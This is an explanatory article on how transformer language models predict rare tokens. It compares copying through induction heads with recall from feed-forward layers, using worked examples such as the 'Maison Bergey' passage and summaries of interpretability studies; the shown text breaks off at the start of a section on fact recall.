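# How transformer models predict rare tokens: copying, induction heads and parametric recall compared

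## Rare tokens and the parts of a transformer that predict them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current language models are transformers, a neural network architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer can predict the next token correctly in two ways. It can copy a token that already occurs in the context, the text it has been given, or it can recall the token from associations stored in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterward. These two ways are easier to tell apart with rare tokens, those with a low overall frequency in the training data, than with common tokens such as "the" and "of", which the weights alone predict quite well.

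### What a rare token costs

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, treat next-token prediction as a classification problem. The bulk of the network turns the context into a vector, and a final matrix turns that vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that a token $v$ with logit $z_v$ gets

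$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. At a single position, this loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm.

Take a token that makes up one in every million tokens of the training text. A model that ignores the context can do no better on average than to give the token this base rate, and it then pays $-\ln(0.000001) = 13.8$ nats each time the token turns up. A model that gives the token probability 0.5 pays 0.69. For scale, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained a transformer with 360 million weights that averaged 2.25 nats per token on held-out text from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. (Papers often report the exponential of the average loss, the perplexity, which for this model was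 9.44.)

If all other logits stay the same, the rare token's logit has to rise by 13.8 to take its probability from one in a million to one half. Some part of the network has to produce this increase, whichever route the model uses.

A large loss does not always mean the model has failed, though. In an example from Zucchet and colleagues, "the cat sat on the" could reasonably continue with "mat", "floor" or "couch", and the context doesn't determine which one the writer chose. If two continuations are equally likely, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 nats.

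### How rare words spread through text

Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly $C/\text{rank}$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the text (Lestrade, 2017, *Unzipping Zipf's law*). The second most frequent word occurs about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. If the law held exactly over 50,000 distinct words, the top 100 would make up about 46% of running text, and the least frequent word would occur a little under twice per million words. But the 40,000 words below rank 10,000 would together make up about 14%. Together, rare words therefore contribute a good deal to the average loss, although each one contributes almost nothing.

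The law is only approximate. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books from Project Gutenberg. One version passed their test on over 40% of the books across the whole range of frequencies. According to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, the curve also steepens among very infrequent words, so the frequencies of the rarest words fall faster than in the arithmetic above.

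Rare words also cluster, which is called burstiness. A surname may occur ten times in one article and then not at all in the next hundred thousand. Language model builders used this long before transformers. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) describes the cache models of Kuhn and De Mori (1990), which are based on the idea that a recently observed word is likely to appear again soon. If one earlier mention raises the probability of the one-in-a-million token to one in a hundred, the loss drops from 13.8 to 4.6 nats, without any analysis of the current sentence.

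*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) split 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia into windows of 1,024 tokens and computed how likely a word was to recur given the number of times it had already appeared in the window. The trend matched the one the paper found in language models, where each repetition of a token makes another more likely. However, common words reach high counts more often than rare ones, so part of the trend in Wikipedia could reflect base rates rather than clustering.

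Pairs of tokens recur in bursts too. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives the example of "Kedavra", which often follows "Avada" in a text about Harry Potter. Most documents never use either word. Arora and colleagues found that most repeated pairs in the Pile came within 100 tokens of their previous occurrence, with a long tail beyond that. They also found more repetition in code and scientific papers, which reuse variable names, citations and technical terms, than in general web text.

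*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, already appear earlier in their context of 4,000 tokens, so a model could in principle copy them. This figure includes every token, even commas and "the", which makes it an upper limit on copying and a poor measure of how often a model needs to copy. Arora and colleagues used a much stricter definition, counting only tokens that complete a bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens) that had occurred earlier in the context but at most 1,250 times in training. Those made up 6.4% of tokens in the Pile. The two corpora differ, but most of the gap between 60% and 6.4% surely comes from the definitions.

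### Rare tokens, rare associations and untrained entries

A rare word may consist of common tokens, because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a limited vocabulary and builds unusual words from smaller pieces. *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications* (2024), whose model had a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, gives the example of "bioinformatics", which can become "bio", "inform" and "atics". In a passage that Arora and colleagues print, the name "Musa Pidcock" becomes five tokens: "Mus", "a", "P", "id" and "cock". Tokens such as "a" and "P" are common, but the full sequence will seldom have appeared in a model's training data.

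The same pattern appears when researchers compare generated text with training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) defines the novelty of a text at length $n$ as the share of its $n$-token sequences that do not occur in the training corpus. At length one, novelty should be close to zero because of how tokenisers work. It can only rise as the sequences get longer, because a corpus that contains a sequence also contains every part of it.

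So "rare" has at least three meanings, and a study of one of them may not carry over to the others:

- A rare token has a low overall frequency in the training data. "Kedavra" would be one, if the vocabulary had a single entry for it.
- A rare association is a pairing seldom seen in training, such as a bigram or a fact, even if each token in it is common. The step from "P" to "id" in "Pidcock" is of this sort once the model takes the preceding name into account.
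- An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that hardly ever came up in training, so that its own weights stayed close to where they started.

A pair of tokens cannot occur more often than its rarer member, so a rare token has only rare associations, but common tokens can also form rare pairs. A rare pair can still be predictable. "Kedavra" may be the only word that ever follows "Avada", and a model that has learned this from a few dozen examples can predict it with confidence.

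### The parts of the model

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer in terms of its residual stream, a vector at each position that begins as the embedding of the token there (a list of numbers that represents the token). Each layer then adds to the vector twice, once through its attention heads and once through its feed-forward layer.

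An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Its query-key match determines which positions the head reads from. The head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at every position so far, scores each pair by a dot product, and passes the scores through a softmax to get weights that sum to one. The value-output map determines what the head carries over: it transforms the vector at each of those positions, and the head adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at the current position. In symbols, the head adds

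$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $X_{\le i}$ stacks the vectors up to position $i$, and $d_h$ is the width of the head. Because the two matrices are separate, a head can find a position by one property and bring back another. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

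The feed-forward layer (or MLP) processes each position's vector independently of the others. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each hidden unit responds to some pattern in the vector and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the stream, so some researchers interpret these layers as key-value memories.

The last part is the output layer, also called the unembedding or LM head. It holds one vector for each vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final state of the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum and the output layer is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can split every logit into contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward layer and the original embedding. (A normalisation step rescales the stream before the output layer, so the split is exact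 only if one treats the scale as fixed.) A rise of 13.8 in a rare token's logit could come from one head that copies the token, from a feed-forward layer that recalls it, or from many small additions.

Attention contributes to recall as well as copying, so recall cannot be attributed to feed-forward layers alone. Copying from a distant position requires attention because nothing else connects positions. Recall often requires it too, because a feed-forward layer can respond to a phrase of several tokens only after attention has gathered them into one vector. Attention heads can also store associations in their own weight matrices.

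Researchers test which components a prediction depends on by intervening in the network. In ablation, they remove or replace a component's output and measure how much the prediction changes. In activation patching, they take a component's output from a run on one text, insert it into a run on another, and check whether the prediction shifts towards the one made for the first text.

### The Maison Bergey

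Arora and colleagues print a passage from the Pile with two models' predictions, and it makes a good running example. A man eats lunch "at the Maison Bergey bistro near his apartment". The excerpt then skips 723 tokens, and a waitress sighs "at the Maison Bergey". The tokeniser splits the name into "Ma", "ison", "Ber" and "gey".

If the model has only this passage as context, it must predict the first "Bergey" from its weights. It is unlikely to succeed unless its training data included this bistro, because many other names could follow "Maison". By the second mention, the name is in the context. The transformer, with 350 million weights, correctly predicted "Ber" and then "gey" there. An RWKV model of the same size, which compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state instead of attending back to it, predicted "Bl" and, when given "Ber", continued with "nd".

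There are four cases, depending on whether the token is in the context and how well the weights store the association. The prompt in the left-hand column of the table, "The theory of relativity was proposed by", comes from *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications*. A well-trained model should predict "Albert" next.

| | Weights hold the association well | Weights hold it poorly or not at all |
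|---|---|---|
| Token occurs earlier in the context | Copying and recall can both supply it: "Albert", in a text that has already named Albert Einstein | Only copying can supply it: "Bergey" at the second mention |
| Token does not occur earlier | Only recall can supply it: "Albert", with no earlier mention | Neither can supply it reliably: "Bergey" at the first mention |

The table sorts cases by the correct token, but a wrong token can also have strong support. In the passage about David Musa Pidcock, 711 omitted tokens separate the first mention from the second. After the second "David", the transformer predicted "Mus", as the context suggested. The RWKV model ranked "Cameron" first, which looks very much like a guess from the weights, although one example is not enough to be sure.

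The columns are also harder to observe than the rows. It is easy to check whether a token appears in the context, but there is no direct way to read off how well a network has stored a pair, so researchers usually estimate this from how often the pair occurred in training. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) return to the Maison Bergey passage and say that the second "Bergey" tests recall from the context only if "Maison Bergey" is a rare bigram in the training data. They say the same of "Dr. Seuss", a name that may well have occurred often enough in training for a model to predict it without the earlier mention.

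## Copying from the context with induction heads

To predict the second "Bergey", a transformer has to find the right token among more than 700 earlier ones and then raise its logit. Raising the logit is easier. Many attention heads, called copying heads, have a value-output map that raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to. They differ in how they select the position to copy from.

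*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A sentence that begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" should end with "John". Three heads late in the network, called name mover heads, do most of the copying. An induction head would instead push the model towards "the", because the last token is "to" and "the" came after the earlier "to".

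A simpler kind of copying head selects positions by token identity alone. A head in a single-layer transformer has little other information to use, because it computes its attention score only from the current token and the token it might attend to. It could attend from "ison" to "Ber" only if training had already paired these tokens in its query-key matrix, which presumably never happened for a bistro that hardly any text mentions. So this head copies from the context, but it needs an association stored in the weights to select what to copy.

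An induction head doesn't need the stored association, because it matches on the token before the one it copies.

### The two-head circuit

The match depends on a second head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head. On the Maison Bergey passage, the circuit works like this:

1. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the position just before and writes an encoding of that token into the residual stream. The position of the first "Ber" now holds "Ber" itself and also a tag for "ison". The tag occupies its own set of directions in the vector, so later heads can read it separately.
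2. More than 700 tokens later, the model reaches the second "ison". The induction head computes a query from this token and compares it with the tags at all earlier positions. The tag at "Ber" matches, so most of the attention goes there.
3. The head's value-output map reads the token at that position, not the tag, and raises the logit of "Ber".

The same steps in symbols, leaving out the scaling factor: let $e(t)$ be the embedding of token $t$, and let $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ be the value-output map of the previous-token head. The induction head's score for position $j$, seen from position $i$, is

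$$s_{ij} = e(t_i)\, W_{QK}\, \left(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\right)^{\top} e(t_{j-1})^{\top}.$$

This depends on the current token $t_i$ and on $t_{j-1}$, the token before the candidate $t_j$, but not on $t_j$ itself. The candidate is used only when the head adds $a_{ij}\, e(t_j)\, W_{OV} W_U$ to the logits, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $W_U$ is the output layer.

An induction head can work in at least one other way. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found evidence of it in GPT-2, which adds a position code to each embedding. In this version, an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position code. The induction head then shifts this code forward by one and attends to the position it indicates.

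With many earlier positions, the match has to score well above the rest to get most of the attention weight. Suppose one of 741 earlier positions has a matching tag and scores 8, while the others score 0. The softmax gives the match a weight of $e^8/(e^8 + 740)$, or 0.80.

| Token at the position | Tag | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ma" | "the" | 0 | 0.0003 |
| "ison" | "Ma" | 0 | 0.0003 |
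| "Ber" | "ison" | 8 | 0.80 |
| "gey" | "Ber" | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 737 others together | various | 0 each | 0.20 |

Suppose also that the head would add 12 to a token's logit if it put all its attention on that token. With an attention weight of 0.80, it adds 9.6 to the logit of "Ber". If the rest of the network gave "Ber" a probability of one in ten thousand, the head raises that probability to about 0.60 and reduces the loss from 9.2 nats to 0.5.

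With a matching score of 5 instead of 8, the weight falls to 0.17 and the boost to 2.0, so the probability of "Ber" is less than one in a thousand. The 740 irrelevant positions each score zero, but together they receive most of the attention. This is one reason copying can fail over long distances.

Once the model has read "Ber", the circuit runs again. The position of the first "gey" carries the tag "Ber", so the head attends there and makes "gey" more likely. An induction head can reproduce a long name or a whole passage this way, one token at a time.

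### Where training frequency still matters

The score formula contains nothing specific to "ison" and "Ber". The product of the two matrices in the middle gives a high score when $t_i$ and $t_{j-1}$ are the same token, whichever token that is. Olsson and colleagues distinguish this from memorising a table of which tokens follow which. In principle, the circuit treats a pair that never occurred in training the same way as a common one.

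The test has to distinguish the tokens of a large vocabulary using few dimensions. The models in that study had 65,536 tokens and heads 64 or 128 dimensions wide, so the matrices cannot fully separate every token from every other. McDougall and colleagues measured something comparable in a GPT-2 Small head that compares the token the model is about to predict with the tokens in the context. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a token's best match was itself, but for the rest, about one token in 23, some other token matched better.

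The circuit also needs usable vectors for the tokens involved. The embedding of "ison" must be distinct enough to match, and the embedding and output vector of "Ber" must be good enough for the head to raise the logit of "Ber" rather than a neighbour's. An under-trained token may not meet these conditions. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) kept under-trained tokens out of their copying tests by shuffling the tokens of real documents instead of drawing random tokens from the vocabulary.

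Frequency also affects a token's starting probability. In the example, a boost of 9.6 raised the probability of "Ber" from 0.0001 to 0.60. The same boost raises a token that starts at 0.000001 to only about 0.015, even if the head finds it equally well.

"Bergey" is a favourable case because its pieces also occur in other words. A word with its own rarely used vocabulary entry would be harder to copy.

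### Random tokens, a bump in training, and ablations

Elhage and colleagues first described the induction circuit in 2021, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Olsson and colleagues, a team at Anthropic that included several of the same researchers, summarise how the earlier team reverse-engineered the circuit from the weights of a small transformer with two layers of attention and no feed-forward layers. Models with one layer did not have induction heads, which makes sense because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

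The 2022 study extended the search to 34 models with up to 13 billion weights. Reading the circuit off the weights was no longer possible in the larger ones, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that then repeats. A head qualifies if it does two things:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
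- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A probe made of random tokens almost entirely rules out recall. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows 4.3 billion ordered pairs, and ordinary text uses only a small part of them, so the model will seldom have seen the pair it has to complete. Random tokens also exclude heads that attend to plausible next tokens. The probe is therefore a good test of copying for rare associations, but it tests rare tokens only if the experimenter selects them.

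Induction heads appeared abruptly during training. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which shows how much a model gains from a longer context. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gain rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. None of these changes occurred in the one-layer model.

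That is a correlation, and anything else that changed in the same window could explain it. So the researchers altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key from the position before:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. A key now contains information about the preceding token, so the circuit no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

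The strongest evidence comes from ablations. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context. Ablations in small models with feed-forward layers pointed the same way, but Olsson and colleagues consider them only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models because of the compute required, so the evidence for those models consists of correlations and individual examples. They also couldn't rule out that large models form other multi-head circuits in the same window, and that these together contribute more than induction heads do.

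The 0.4-nat gain is an average over all kinds of tokens, and the study does not report how much of it comes from rare ones.

In a comment that accompanies the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how closely the heads follow the textbook description. He replaced a head's attention in two-layer models with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one position back preserved 99% of its contribution. Restricting the induction head to exact matches and the first token of the text preserved only about 65%. Letting it also match on two preceding tokens added 10 percentage points. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore came from something other than exact matching on one or two tokens.

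### When a token has had several successors

The textbook rule doesn't specify which token to predict if the current token has occurred several times with different successors. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. Models were worse at predicting "Potter" there after induction heads had formed than before.

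Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested whether induction heads can do better than this. They arranged a few random tokens into chunks with different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and joined the chunks at random. Because "c" sometimes precedes "a" and sometimes "b", a model can tell which comes next only from the tokens before "c".

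Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, learned to predict these sequences from the context alone. Some of their induction heads, mostly in earlier layers, spread their attention over all the tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the context. Others, in later layers, learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk.

These induction heads seem to get the information they need from what Saanum and colleagues call context matching heads. Some of these attend one token back, like an ordinary previous-token head, and others attend to several preceding tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed one context matching head and examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mainly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the right one. This is surprising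 because the removed head attends only one token back. The researchers suggest that a chain of context matching heads can pass information forward from further away, with each head adding a step.

They then tried 16 English sentences, each in two orders. One sentence mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate bridge, then stops after "San" when naming the city the writer liked because of the Alamo. A late induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally.

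This does not cleanly separate copying from recall, because a model may well have learned in training that the Alamo is in San Antonio. That stored fact could steer the induction head towards the right token to copy. Another of the sentences separates them better because it is about two invented planets, Fulty and Julty, which the weights can't hold any facts about.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that spreading a head's attention over imperfect matches can be statistically sound. Before neural networks, language models estimated probabilities by counting n-grams, sequences of $n$ tokens. Pure counting works poorly for rare sequences, because when a sequence has appeared only once, the token that followed it gets a probability of 1 and every other token gets 0. Researchers therefore smoothed the counts, for instance by mixing in estimates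 from shorter sequences.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a two-layer attention circuit can do something similar. The first layer has $k$ heads that look back one, two, and up to $k$ tokens. The second has one induction head. If all $k$ preceding tokens count equally, the circuit gives token $m$ the probability

$$p(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta o_s}}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_s e^{\beta o_s}}.$$

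Here $o_s$ is how many of the $k$ tokens before position $s$ match the corresponding tokens among the $k$ most recent, $\beta$ sets how sharply the head's attention concentrates on full matches, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The terms with $\kappa$ come from a special token at the beginning of the sequence and vanish without it. Attention to this token acts like a small count added equally to every vocabulary entry.

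Take $k=2$ and the context "Ma", "ison", without the special token. Say one earlier position matches on both tokens and holds "Ber", four positions with other tokens match on one, and 735 match on none. With $\beta = 5$, "Ber" gets a probability of 0.94. With $\beta = 3$ it gets 0.33, because the weaker matches now count for more. (In this construction the attention weights are the probabilities. In an ordinary language model they only determine how much the head adds to the logits.)

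This trade-off matters for rare associations because the context often contains only one earlier example. Smoothing reduces the loss if the next token is different, but it also lowers the probability of "Ber" when copying would have been right.

Trained two-layer transformers, including a standard one with feed-forward layers, developed attention patterns like those in the proof. In one version of the task, contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar successors. On this version, the trained models outperformed every baseline that added a fixed count, and they gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to one on the token before it. The experiments used random sequences with a five-token vocabulary and $k=2$, so every token was common. They show that induction heads can learn to smooth, but it is still unknown how much the heads of a large language model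 do so on text with rare names.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Induction heads do not always copy literally. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching with random tokens, but only 0.20 on copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text verbatim.

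Feucht and colleagues propose that models have two separate routes for copying. Token induction heads, the kind described so far, copy the next token. Concept induction heads copy a whole word or name by attending to its last token, where models tend to gather information about the whole. At the second "ison", a token head would attend to "Ber" and a concept head to "gey".

Feucht and colleagues looked for concept heads by activation patching. Each prompt contained a series of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, then repeated this sequence through the first token of the name. A corrupted version replaced the whole first half with different tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the intact run, at the last random token before the name, inserted it into the corrupted run, and measured how much the probability of the name's second token rose. In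 the bistro example, this would mean patching a head at "ison" and checking whether "gey" becomes more likely after "Ber". A head that carries only the next token would help with "Ber" but not with "gey". To find token heads, they used random tokens in place of the name as well and measured the effect on the first of these.

The two searches found mostly different heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, four openly available models with about seven or eight billion weights each.

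The next experiments ablated attention heads in models that had to continue lists of ten words, either by copying them or by giving translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, removing the top concept heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Removing the top token heads destroyed the copying of nonsense tokens but left the tasks that depend on meaning largely unharmed. Copying English words survived both ablations, presumably because either set of heads is enough.

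When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7b and prompted it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased instead. For example, "In many cases" became "many times", and a phrase about not being without pleasure disappeared. After the same intervention, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression with the same purpose. On the word lists, Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b showed a similar split between copying meaning and copying exact tokens, but the effects of removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

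This matters for rare tokens because a surname such as "Bergey" has no synonym and must be copied exactly. The concept route can probably help with a name that the model knows, and the names in this study came from a dataset of facts about real people and things. But a model that has never come across the bistro may not treat its name as a unit. It would then depend on the token heads, much as it does with nonsense tokens.

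### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads do the opposite of copying. McDougall and colleagues studied one in GPT-2 Small, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and called its behavior copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

The head does this for most of the vocabulary. When the researchers computed the effect of attending to each token, that token's own logit was among the 10 lowered most in 84.7% of cases. They also built a simplified version of the head that could only lower the logit of a token it attended to, and only for the 5% of context tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly. On web text, this version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

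Suppression is useful in a sentence about Adobe users and their "Adobe passwords", where the second "Adobe" is a poor reason to predict a third. Copying heads therefore raise the logit of a repeated token while suppression heads lower it, and the boost of 9.6 in the worked example would be only one of the terms in that logit. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when suppression switches on or how strong it is in a given context.

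Copy suppression also complicates ablation experiments, because it can make a copying head look less important than it is. If someone removes a copying head, the copied token no longer has a high logit, so the suppression head stops lowering it, which offsets part of the damage. In the "John and Mary" task, two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation when McDougall and colleagues removed the three name mover heads.

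In the preprint *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the top induction head from each of eight small models and measured how much copying ability each lost on a synthetic task. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer instead reduced copying ability more in five of the eight models.

| Model | Damage from removing the top induction head | Damage from removing the feed-forward block | Head compared with random heads (z-score) |
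|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| OPT-350m | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-70m | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.89 |
| OPT-125m | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.57 |
| Pythia-160m | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.25 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.07 |

The last column compares the effect of removing the top induction head with the effects of removing 24 random heads, in standard deviations. The top head stood out from the random heads in the three models where it mattered more than the feed-forward block, but not in the five where the feed-forward block mattered more.

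So the result is weak evidence that feed-forward layers, which work on one position at a time, do the copying. More likely, removing a whole block disturbs the input to later layers, including any induction heads in them. The small effect of removing a single head could mean that other induction heads do the same job. In GPT-2 Small, self-repair may also hide some of the damage.

Saanum and colleagues removed all induction heads at once. On their chunk sequences, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to predict part of the pattern.

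## Recall from the weights through feed-forward layers

If a text hasn't mentioned Einstein, a model completing "The theory of relativity was proposed by" has to recall "Albert" from its weights. Most research on this kind of recall has focused on the feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated these layers as memories that pair a pattern in the text with a prediction, and examined what the memories of a trained model contain. The inventors of the transformer had already pointed out that the layers could be interpreted this way, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022).

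### A layer as a sum over neurons

Each hidden unit, or neuron, in a feed-forward layer has an input vector $k_i$, called its key, and an output vector $v_i$, called its value. For the vector $x$ at the current position, the layer's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the neuron's activation $m_i$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

In the simplest case, the nonlinear function $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron whose pattern is absent adds nothing. A neuron's key and value stay fixed after training, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from each new context.

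Because the output layer is linear, the neurons change the logit of token $t$ by $\sum_i m_i\,(v_i \cdot u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the token's output vector. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that each term multiplies a score $v_i \cdot u_t$, which is fixed for each neuron and token, by an activation $m_i$, which depends on the input but not on $t$. Each neuron therefore has a fixed list of tokens whose logits it raises or lowers, and the input determines only the size of the change.

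A toy example has three dimensions, three neurons and three tokens. The output vectors are (0, 1, 2) for "Kedavra", (0, 2, 0) for "wand" and (2, 0, 0) for "the". The last token in the input is "Avada", and the vector at that position is $x = (2, 1, 0)$. The first number marks the token "Avada" and the second marks a text about magic.

- Neuron 1 detects "Avada", with key (2, 0, 0) and value (−0.5, 0, 1.5).
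- Neuron 2 detects magic, with key (0, 1, 0) and value (0, 1, 0).
- Neuron 3 detects sport, with key (−1, 0, 1) and value (1, 0, −1).

The dot products of $x$ with the keys are 4, 1 and −2, so the activations are 4, 1 and 0. The value of neuron 1 has a dot product of 3 with the output vector of "Kedavra", so this neuron adds 4 × 3 = 12 to that logit. If this is the last layer and there is no normalisation, the logits are:

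| | "Kedavra" | "wand" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before the layer | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Neuron 1 (activation 4) | +12 | 0 | −4 |
| Neuron 2 (activation 1) | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 (activation 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit after the layer | 14 | 4 | 0 |

The layer raises the logit of "Kedavra" by 13. In a full vocabulary, that would raise a token's probability from one in a million to about 0.31 if the other logits stayed the same. If neuron 1 matched "Avada" less well and its activation were 1, the logit would rise by only 4, and the probability would stay below one in ten thousand. A model can thus have a neuron for a rare pair and still fail to recall it.

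### What keys respond to and what values promote

Geva and her colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million weights, trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They randomly picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they searched the training data for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

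Annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns concerned surface wording. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From about the tenth layer up, more patterns concerned meaning, such as text about television shows. Deleting the last token from the beginning of a sentence also changed a key's activation less in the upper layers, which fits the annotations. Still, only one person annotated each key, and the study had no random keys for comparison.

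To read the values, the researchers multiplied each one by the output layer and noted which token scored highest. They then checked whether this was the next token in the example that activated the key most. It almost never was in the first ten layers, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. So most neurons don't simply store a phrase and its next token, though a few come close. One neuron's top token was "part", which came next in 92% of the 50 examples that activated it most, including one with the phrase "owing in large part".

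In 2022, Geva and colleagues compared value vectors with random vectors. Annotators examined the 30 tokens that each vector promotes most and looked for concepts that at least four of them shared. One GPT-2 value vector, for example, promoted tokens including "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to such a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The researchers think they underestimated the number of concepts because uncommon words and word fragments are hard to interpret without context, so the method probably works worst for rare tokens.

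They also tested whether a token reaches the top because neurons raise its score or because they lower its rivals' scores. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the ten strongest neurons in a layer gave the eventual prediction a mean score of 1.3 when it took first place. When a leading token dropped sharply, they gave it a mean score of 0.1, so falling tokens mostly seem to be overtaken rather than pushed down. In the Wikipedia model, the mean scores were close to zero in both cases, although the largest positive scores were again higher for tokens that took first place.

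A neuron that promotes drinks in general can't select one unusual drink by itself. The 2020 study found that an input typically activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may be enough to store very common patterns. If so, predicting a rare token would depend more on the combined output of many neurons, though the study didn't sort its results by token frequency.

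### How a model recalls one fact

The toy layer needed only the current token. A fact about an entity is harder to recall because the prompt spreads the necessary information over several positions. In "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple", the final token is "by", so attention has to move the rest of the information to that position from earlier tokens.

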